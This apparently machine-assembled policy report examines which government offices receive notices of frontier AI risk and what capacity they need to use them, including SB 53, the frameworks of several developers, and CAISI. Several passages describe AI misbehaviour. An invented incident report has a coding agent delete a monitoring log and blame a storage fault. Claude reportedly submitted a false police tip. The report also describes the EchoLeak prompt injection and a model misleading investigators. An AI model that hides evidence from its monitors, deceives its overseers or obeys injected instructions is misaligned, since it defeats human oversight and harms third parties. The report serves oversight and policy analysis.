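# Government bodies that receive notices of frontier AI risk, and their capacity to use them

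## What governments are told about frontier AI, and how a body comes to be told

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually learn of a model's dangers first, because they run the tests, can use the model internally before its public release, and hold the records when something goes wrong. Governments have set up ways to get some of this information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain events. The American and British governments run technical institutes that test models under voluntary agreements. Several large developers have also published safety frameworks, which explain how the company will find and control severe risks, and some include a promise to inform the authorities.

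The offices that receive these notices have little in common. California's is an emergency-management agency, and New York's is part of a financial regulator. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, the British one is part of the technology department, and the European Union's office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The offices also differ widely in capacity, meaning what an office needs to reach a sound judgement about a warning and pass that judgement to someone who can act on it.

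### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad range of data and can perform many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, uses "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models. That definition is too imprecise for a law, because a company has to know whether a legal duty applies to it, preferably before it starts training a model.

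California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, instead defines a frontier model by a numerical threshold. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

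The number measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. An efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. SB 53 encourages the developer of such a model to report incidents but does not require it. Bommasani and colleagues regard compute thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and they want governments to be able to replace the measure itself as well as the figure. SB 53 partly provides for this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but they change only if the legislature acts.

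The harm at the centre of the law is catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a list:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
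- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total, because the thresholds apply to a single incident.

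Companies give the statutory terms other meanings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and the company addresses the statutory meaning elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU AI Act's systemic risks. An official who reads that a model poses no catastrophic risk has to check which definition the writer used.

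### Three kinds of notice

A notice is any communication in which a developer tells a government body about a risk from its models. There are three kinds of notice, which differ mainly in when they arrive.

In a *capability notice*, a developer tells a government body, before any harm occurs, that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability or may soon reach it. For instance, a company might find that an unreleased model can guide someone with undergraduate training in biology through producing a known pathogen, and inform a national security office that week.

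A *risk summary* comes on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Under SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. One risk from internal use is sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside the big AI companies. A model there could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety, and nobody outside the company is in a position to see that happen.

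An *incident report* comes afterwards. California and New York call the reportable event a "critical safety incident", and EU law calls it a "serious incident". SB 53 covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
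- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured a bystander, the developer would have to report it. Unlike the other items, the deception item doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It is an early warning about a model's behaviour, though the legislature listed it as an incident.

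Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reports are useful because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot stop every serious harm. They add that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers specific to AI. A capability notice may come while there is still time to prevent harm. Yet SB 53 does not separately require developers to warn the state privately, before release, that a model has become dangerous. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments on its website no later than the day it deploys a new model, so officials can read them when the public does. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and these may well include the details officials would most want. It must keep the full text for five years, but the redaction rules do not require it to send that text to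 anyone.

### How a body comes to be told

A designated recipient is the government body that a law, an agreement or a developer's framework names to receive notices of frontier AI risk. The recipient's standing differs depending on which of the three names it.

A statute is the firmest basis for receiving notices, because it binds every developer within its scope, including those that would rather not cooperate. SB 53 names the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) as a recipient. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), in effect from 1 January 2027, creates an office for the purpose inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the EU AI Act, serious incident reports go to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute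 (AEI), a Washington think tank, also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted incident reporting for frontier AI.

A statute can also designate a recipient by description instead of by name. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an "appropriate" authority, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Listing every such agency would have been impractical, but the developer has to choose one quickly, and the agency it chooses may never have heard of SB 53.

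The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's July 2026 page on its voluntary commitments lists both among the organisations that have tested its models, along with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. An institute that tests a model learns about it first-hand, so it does not depend entirely on what the developer chooses to write down. But these agreements cover only developers willing to sign them.

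The remaining route is through the developers' own frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, comes close to promising a capability notice. It defines "critical capability levels" as the abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". That information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and the company's plans for reducing the risk.

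Under this clause, Google would tell a government only if it concluded that a model had reached a critical level, that its safeguards had not dealt with the risk, that the public at large was in danger, and that sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. The clause therefore does not cover a model that reaches a critical level behind safeguards Google considers adequate, though an outside body would probably most like to check that judgement. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels for early warning, but crossing one leads to internal analysis and a response plan, with no promise to tell a government.

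Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to promising a risk summary. Meta will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and, "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary of these assessments". This is much like the SB 53 duty, except that Meta doesn't name the California office. Meta also promises expedited updates if it sees an "unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities" in the areas its framework covers (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control). Such an update could serve as a capability notice, although Meta doesn't define "unprecedentedly rapid" or specify who would get the update. Its only commitment on incidents is "reporting critical incidents as appropriate".

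OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. When an incident is reportable, OpenAI gathers the relevant information for "reporting to appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". Readers have to look up those authorities and deadlines in the statutes. The company also considers whether any other outreach is advisable, including under its voluntary commitments. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also draws on the Code, taking some of its terminology from the chapter on safety and security.

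Anthropic's voluntary policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, contains no promise to notify a government body. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions. The unredacted report goes to at least 200 employees, and the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the board, also receive the report. In some circumstances outside reviewers get a nearly complete version. The closest thing to a notice is a commitment about models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will identify the most worrying threat pathways, write policy recommendations and "share this content with policymakers". Anthropic says it will address regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy "through separate documents".

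The main one of those documents is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes it as the framework for meeting SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, including how Anthropic responds to safety incidents, and says the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic's reporting obligations are therefore in the compliance framework rather than the better-known policy.

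Google, Meta and OpenAI all refer to "appropriate" or "relevant" authorities without naming one, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has no such clause. There are decent reasons for this vagueness. Governments rename and reorganise their offices, the companies operate in many countries, and a stolen model and a biological threat may need to be reported to different bodies. But an office that no company has named cannot plan its staffing or secure communication channels around the promise, and it would have trouble showing that a company had broken it.

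A promise in a company's framework can still become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the law, and METR's guide to frontier AI regulation puts the fine for failing to do so at up to $1 million per violation. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but a California State Assembly committee analysis found that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A promise that uses phrases like "aim to share" or "as appropriate" leaves little to enforce.

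Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would require developers by law to report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur. The core tenets for federal legislation it listed in December 2025 covered published frameworks, system cards (public documents on a model's testing and results) and whistleblower protection, but did not mention incident reports.

### Recipients, evaluators, enforcers and affected parties

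People easily confuse receiving notices with three other roles. An evaluator tests models. An enforcer can penalise a developer that breaks the rules. An affected party is a person or organisation that a model's actions have affected, whether or not anyone had a duty to tell them.

One body can hold several of these roles. CAISI and UK AISI evaluate models and also hear from developers, and the EU AI Office supervises the same companies that report to it. Cal OES has a narrower role. It collects and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test models, and the state's Attorney General is responsible for seeking penalties in court. METR also evaluates models, but it is not a government body.

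A 2026 case shows how late a public body can hear of an incident when its only connection is being affected by it. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic's "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" described several cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and called the impact minimal. The police learned of the tip's origin about two months late. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October coverage that included Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip".

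It is hard to find a rule that entitled the police to a notice. Nobody died or was injured, so the false tip was not a critical safety incident on those grounds. SB 53's deception item covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape oversight, but this model misled a third party. The 24-hour duty can make a police department a recipient, but only when a critical safety incident also threatens imminent death or serious injury. Anthropic's list of testing bodies does not include city police departments, and its voluntary policy does not promise to inform an organisation whose website a model has misused.

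A stricter reporting deadline might not have helped much either. The police complained about detection as well as reporting, and the usual 15-day period under SB 53 starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A duty to tell affected parties would be closer to data-breach laws, which require companies to inform people whose records have leaked. SB 53 requires developers to notify officials responsible for public safety in general, and does not require them to inform the victim as such.

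The main recipients, and the footing on which developers inform them, compare as follows.

| Body | Legal basis | Kind of notice | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with developers | Capability notice, largely through testing | No |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Capability notice, largely through testing | No |
| Cal OES (California) | SB 53 | Incident report; risk summary on internal use | Yes; risk summaries from large frontier developers only |
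| Law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction | SB 53 | Incident report, where death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, within 24 hours |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services (New York) | RAISE Act | Incident report | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Incident report; documentation of a model's risks | Yes, for models with systemic risk; signing the Code is voluntary |
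| Unnamed "appropriate" or "relevant" authorities | Frameworks of Google and Meta | Capability notice (Google); risk summary (Meta) | No, unless the promise is part of a framework published under SB 53 |

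## What it takes for an office to use a notice

A law can make a developer send a warning to a government office, but it cannot make the office understand the warning. Before a notice leads to any useful action, somebody has to do six things with it, in roughly this order:

1. receive it without letting it leak (secure intake);
2. decide how urgent and serious it is (triage);
3. work out what it means technically (interpretation);
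4. check that it is true and complete (verification);
5. get the result to someone with the power to act (a route to action);
6. keep it in a form that allows comparison with later notices (memory).

An office's capacity is its ability to do these things, with its own staff or with help it can get quickly. The steps depend on each other. Even a very good technical analysis has no effect if no one with authority reads it, and a well-connected office can do harm by passing on a mistaken account.

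### The proposals of 2024

Researchers drew up several detailed plans for such an office in 2024, when the United States had a compulsory reporting system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results, and a bureau of the Commerce Department received the reports. The order is no longer in force, so the plans' proposals for repairing that system are out of date, but their accounts of what a recipient needs are still relevant.

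In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed four characteristics of a good government recipient. It can keep highly sensitive information secure, has the technical competence to draw conclusions from what it reads, has the resources and legal authority to respond, and is independent enough to respond impartially. They thought governments would need significant time and talent to develop all four.

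*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, draws on interviews with 66 experts and proposes a reporting system modeled on cybersecurity, where a person who discovers a software flaw tells those who can fix it before the public learns of it. "Finders" (mostly the developers) send evidence of dangerous capabilities to a "coordinator", ideally inside the government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", such as health or cybersecurity agencies, to act on. The coordinator needs technical expertise, impartiality, very strong security, and the trust of both the companies and the agencies.

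The two lists overlap on expertise, security and independence, but they differ on power. Kolt and colleagues expected the recipient to make policy, so they wanted it to have legal authority. O'Brien and colleagues expected other agencies to do most of the responding, so their coordinator depends more on its connections.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how a warning can get lost inside a government. It divides preparedness into detection (officials receive the information), escalation (officials recognise the threat and tell their seniors) and response (the government acts in time). The paper relies mostly on imagined scenarios, which can show where a system might break but not how often.

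### Secure intake

A leaked notice can help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues argued that defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only while attackers don't know it exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. An attacker who reads the notice in an office's inbox learns that the capability exists. Companies also fear that poor security at other organizations will expose their trade secrets, so an office with poor security will probably receive vaguer notices.

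The 2024 proposals differ on how much information reports should include. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive descriptions of a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, including for upcoming training runs. O'Brien and colleagues would leave all of that out, because a thief could use it to develop a competing system. Their reports would cover the tests for dangerous capabilities and the results, the safeguards, and the computing power behind the model.

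The narrower list seems right for a general inbox. An investigator may need the sensitive material later, but the office does not have to store it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests that developers set up secure access programmes, which could let investigators examine a model on the company's premises.

### Triage

In an office without triage, staff read notices in order of arrival, so an urgent one waits behind the rest, and the wait grows with the number of notices. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies afraid of penalties would report too much, and pointed to the troubles of the CyberTipline, an American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues foresaw that California's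 government might not have enough resources to monitor reports.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended adapting a scheme that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. Staff assign each flaw a level such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", rather than a score from one to ten, based on factors like its technical impact and the possible harm to the public. People can see from such a label what to do next, but they have to agree on how much harm each label stands for. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, while another might use that label only if the expected toll were a thousand.

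Under the same proposal, AI companies and established evaluators could receive an electronic signature that flags their reports as high priority. This would save time, but accurate warnings from people without a signature would wait longer.

Under SB 53, the developer does the first round of triage by deciding whether the 24-hour or the 15-day deadline applies. When a report arrives on the fifteenth day, the developer has judged that it could wait, and the office needs someone who can disagree with that judgement.

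*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Choosing carefully at the start matters because the categories that staff adopt in the first year limit the comparisons they can make in later years.

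### Interpretation: an invented incident report

SB 53 sets a minimum of four items for the form on which developers report a critical safety incident. Suppose that a developer files this imaginary report:

- **Date of the incident:** 3 November 2026.
- **Why it qualifies:** A frontier model used deceptive techniques to get round our monitoring. This happened outside any test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.
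- **Short plain statement:** A model working as a coding agent deleted part of the activity log that our monitoring system reads. When an engineer asked about the gap, the model blamed a storage fault. We found no storage fault. We stopped the agent and have corrected the problem.
- **Associated with internal use of a frontier model:** Yes.

A generalist can learn from this that the developer thinks the event was serious, that it happened inside the company, and that the company believes it has dealt with the problem. But the generalist cannot tell whether the report is on time, because the 15-day period runs from discovery and the form records only the date of the incident. They also cannot tell whether "corrected" means that engineers retrained the model or only restored a file.

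The larger problem is that the statement fits several quite different events.

| What may have happened | Evidence that would help to settle it | Who would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the log while clearing disk space, then guessed wrongly at the cause of the gap | The agent's instructions and the full list of files it deleted | Perhaps nobody outside the company |
| An outsider hid instructions in a document that the agent read, and the agent followed them | The documents and web pages the agent had opened | Law enforcement, a cybersecurity agency and other companies whose agents read similar material |
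| The model deleted the log to avoid the monitoring | The model's written reasoning, and repeated trials with the same version | A body that can test the model, and officials who deal with other developers |

A specialist would see these possibilities quickly and ask questions to separate them. Most of the questions below follow from the kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues think investigators need:

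- Which exact version of the model was it, and are other copies still running, inside the company or for customers?
- What task did the agent have, and what had its developer and user told it to do?
- Is there a second log that the agent could not edit, and what did the agent do during the gap?
- What does the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working through a task) contain about the monitoring? Did the developer penalise suspicious reasoning in training, which can teach a model to hide it?
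- Which tools and accounts could the agent use, and why was it able to delete the log at all?
- When did the behaviour begin, and has anyone searched for it in earlier work?
- What exactly did the company change, and does the behaviour return when engineers run the same version under the same conditions?

The question about running copies should come first, because the answer could show that a two-week-old report is still an emergency. Nothing on the form would prompt a generalist to ask it.

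EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the same difficulty in a real case. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain it from the public record but could not determine why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs and reasoning traces, an outsider cannot tell which happened or be confident that the fix is adequate.

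### Verification

An office that cannot check a notice can only repeat the developer's account, which seems more official as it passes to more senior officials. This matters especially for California, whose law follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify".

The Carnegie report explains the reasoning behind the approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench poor policies, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. The state therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check the claims. This argument is persuasive as long as the checking takes place, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

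Asking questions and inspecting records takes fewer resources than any other way of checking a notice, but an office needs the right to do both. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report itself give the exact version of the model, its settings and the tools it used. They say the developer should keep the complete logs, the training documentation and a list of recent changes, and hand them over on request. The SB 53 minimum includes none of these.

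Developers can also delete records before an office asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the company stored nothing by default. A careful developer would save the logs as soon as it found an incident, but an office that takes a month to ask its first question depends on the developer having done so. It would do better to ask, on the day the report arrives, for the logs to be kept.

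Investigators with access to the model can make a stronger check by trying to reproduce the event. They need the same version, the same settings and often the surrounding software. Even then, the result may mislead them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. Reasoning traces are also imperfect evidence, because they do not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

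A government can run tests itself, place its own auditors inside companies to observe the companies' tests, or rely on another body's work. O'Brien and colleagues discussed all three and warned against relying entirely on what the industry says. The people who check should also be independent of the developer, which is difficult in a field this small. One person who worked on the Carnegie report is now at Cal OES, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group is at OpenAI.

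### A route to someone who can act

An office may fail to act on a notice even after an official has judged it correctly. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a worrying report and does not know whom to tell. If the official does find someone senior, that person may not see the danger. A model that helps to design a virus is obviously alarming, but one that greatly speeds up AI research sounds like good news to anyone who doesn't already know why some researchers fear that such progress could outrun human control.

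The proposed remedies are mostly ordinary emergency planning: written plans with names and telephone numbers, agreed triggers for using them, and regular drills. They also include briefings for national security officials. Skill in building AI systems does not fully overlap with skill in thinking through threats.

Some notices don't clearly belong to any one agency. Under the O'Brien plan, the health department would probably lead on biological weapons and CISA on cyberattacks, but deception and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) don't fit any existing agency's duties as neatly. The coordinator would have to handle those risks until a better-suited body took them over. The imaginary report above could easily be a notice of this kind.

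O'Brien and colleagues use a hypothetical case to illustrate a working reporting route. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country attacks with a similar model and achieves very little. Because the outcome is invented, the case is not evidence that the plan would work. It shows how many people have to be ready beforehand, including evaluators at CISA who can test the company's claim.

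### Memory

An office needs records of past notices so that it can compare new ones with them. Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted warned that small increases in capability can add up over time, and wanted governments to prepare for closer monitoring. Each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single notice would cause alarm.

Notices are harder to compare than to file. Interviewees told O'Brien and colleagues that companies' tests are often incompatible, so comparing one firm's results with another's may reveal little. Incidents can be hard to compare too. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the system misread a stop sign. A coarse database could record both as collisions with the same technical cause, and its users would miss the difference that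 matters for prevention. Matias and Zhang say that no standards yet exist for AI incidents, and that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops them.

Events in 2026 suggest that knowing about one incident can help uncover others like it. Matias and Zhang recount that OpenAI ran a security evaluation that summer without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then knew what to search for, and quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A recipient of notices could prompt such searches routinely, but it would need to record at least the model version, the type of failure and the tools involved, in the same way each time.

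### Whether an office that only forwards notices needs expertise

An office could avoid most of this work by serving as a secure mailbox, forwarding each notice to an agency that already has specialists and leaving the judgement to them. This is cheap, avoids duplicating expertise, and means fewer people handle sensitive material. Kolt and colleagues thought that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients for notices in their own fields. A mailbox may be enough when a notice plainly concerns a biological weapon and the company sending it has labelled it correctly.

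But someone still has to decide who should receive the notice and how fast to send it. The imaginary report could belong with the police, a testing institute or nobody. Sending every notice to every agency avoids the choice, but it makes a leak more likely and leaves each agency to do its own triage, and each may assume that another is handling the matter. The sender's label may also be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues wanted staff who could check whether a "cyber" result was about cyber, so that it would reach the right defenders. They noted that the government's existing incident hotlines do not have AI experts on staff by default.

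Although the coordinator would mainly sort reports and pass them on, they estimated that it would need 15 full-time staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The estimate is rough, since they adapted it from CISA's budget for managing software flaws. A state office that receives a handful of reports could manage with far fewer people.

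An office that only forwards notices does not need a laboratory or access to models. It still needs someone on call who can read four short answers, recognize that they might describe an attack in progress, and phone the right agency the same day.

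## The US federal recipients: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the security agencies

The US government employs people who could understand a frontier developer's warning, but they work in several agencies, and no federal law specifies which one a developer should notify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is a very large military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 2026 the White House gave the NSA much of the responsibility for assessing new models, but the companies kept talking to both agencies.

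### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center a new mandate in June of that year to concentrate on national security risks and foreign AI. The center went on testing models, although Axios had expected a turn from safety towards faster AI development.

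A second renaming followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for the switch and lets older documents keep their titles. The order also defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems until Congress decides otherwise.

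CAISI was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST revised its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The center had its new name by 12 October, when Reuters used it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most documents about the center's agreements, budget and staff predate the change and use the older name.

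### The testing agreements

NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the country considers burdensome. A developer could reasonably report an incident to CAISI first, but the office's listed duties do not include receiving such reports or acting on them.

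CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships continue under updated memoranda. On 5 May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier agreements had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy.

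The developer lets CAISI test a model before its public release, and often supplies a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. CAISI shares what it learns, which the company may use to improve the product. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

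These arrangements are voluntary, and they are better suited to reporting a model's capabilities than to reporting events between tests. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to tell CAISI about incidents or about alarming results that a company obtains on its own, and no penalty for a company that signs an agreement and then withholds a model.

According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements that same month without explaining why. This took away an official description of what each side had promised, though it did not end the agreements.

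### Money, staff and skill

Accounts put CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. According to IFP, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the year. The center also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and counting half of it brings the 2026 figure to about $15 million. For fiscal year 2027, the president requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems and more work on Chinese models.

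IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. These estimates come from an advocate of a larger CAISI, but IFP has published the assumptions behind them. It assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would cover about 43 such employees and leave nothing for computing, which puts a rough ceiling on CAISI's present staff. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

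That budget is well above what O'Brien and colleagues thought their coordinator would need to handle notices. But CAISI also has to run evaluations, help with standards and track foreign models, all of which require the same scarce specialists.

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. These specialists could read the invented report about a deleted activity log and ask for the model version and the second log. They could also test the model if the developer agreed, but this takes a lot of labour. According to IFP, evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to draw out its full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check that it did not succeed by brute force or fail because a question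 was faulty.

CAISI can't require any of this, because its responsibilities have no basis in statute. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would protect CAISI from an administration that wanted to abolish it, but the center would still depend on developers' cooperation.

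### Leadership and the route to a decision

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. A director's background affects which companies will confide in an office that receives risk notices, and Anthropic's rivals might have worried about a former Anthropic employee reading their secrets. After the removal, any developer might now wonder whether CAISI's leaders can keep their jobs when the White House quarrels with a company.

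In June, the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities involved, and his office seems to have run its own tests days before the block. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI's evaluations apparently counted for little. The center had done the interpretation and at least some of the verification, but it lacked a dependable route to someone who could act.

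In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center. The move might bring CAISI's experts closer to decisions, but it would take three senior people out of a small office and have them report to officials who might not stay. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported Cairncross's departure less than six weeks later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and since October the president's "AI czar", then temporarily took over the cyber office too, according to *Intelligence chief Jay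 Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The administration also restricted what CAISI could publish. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the center. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its findings as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

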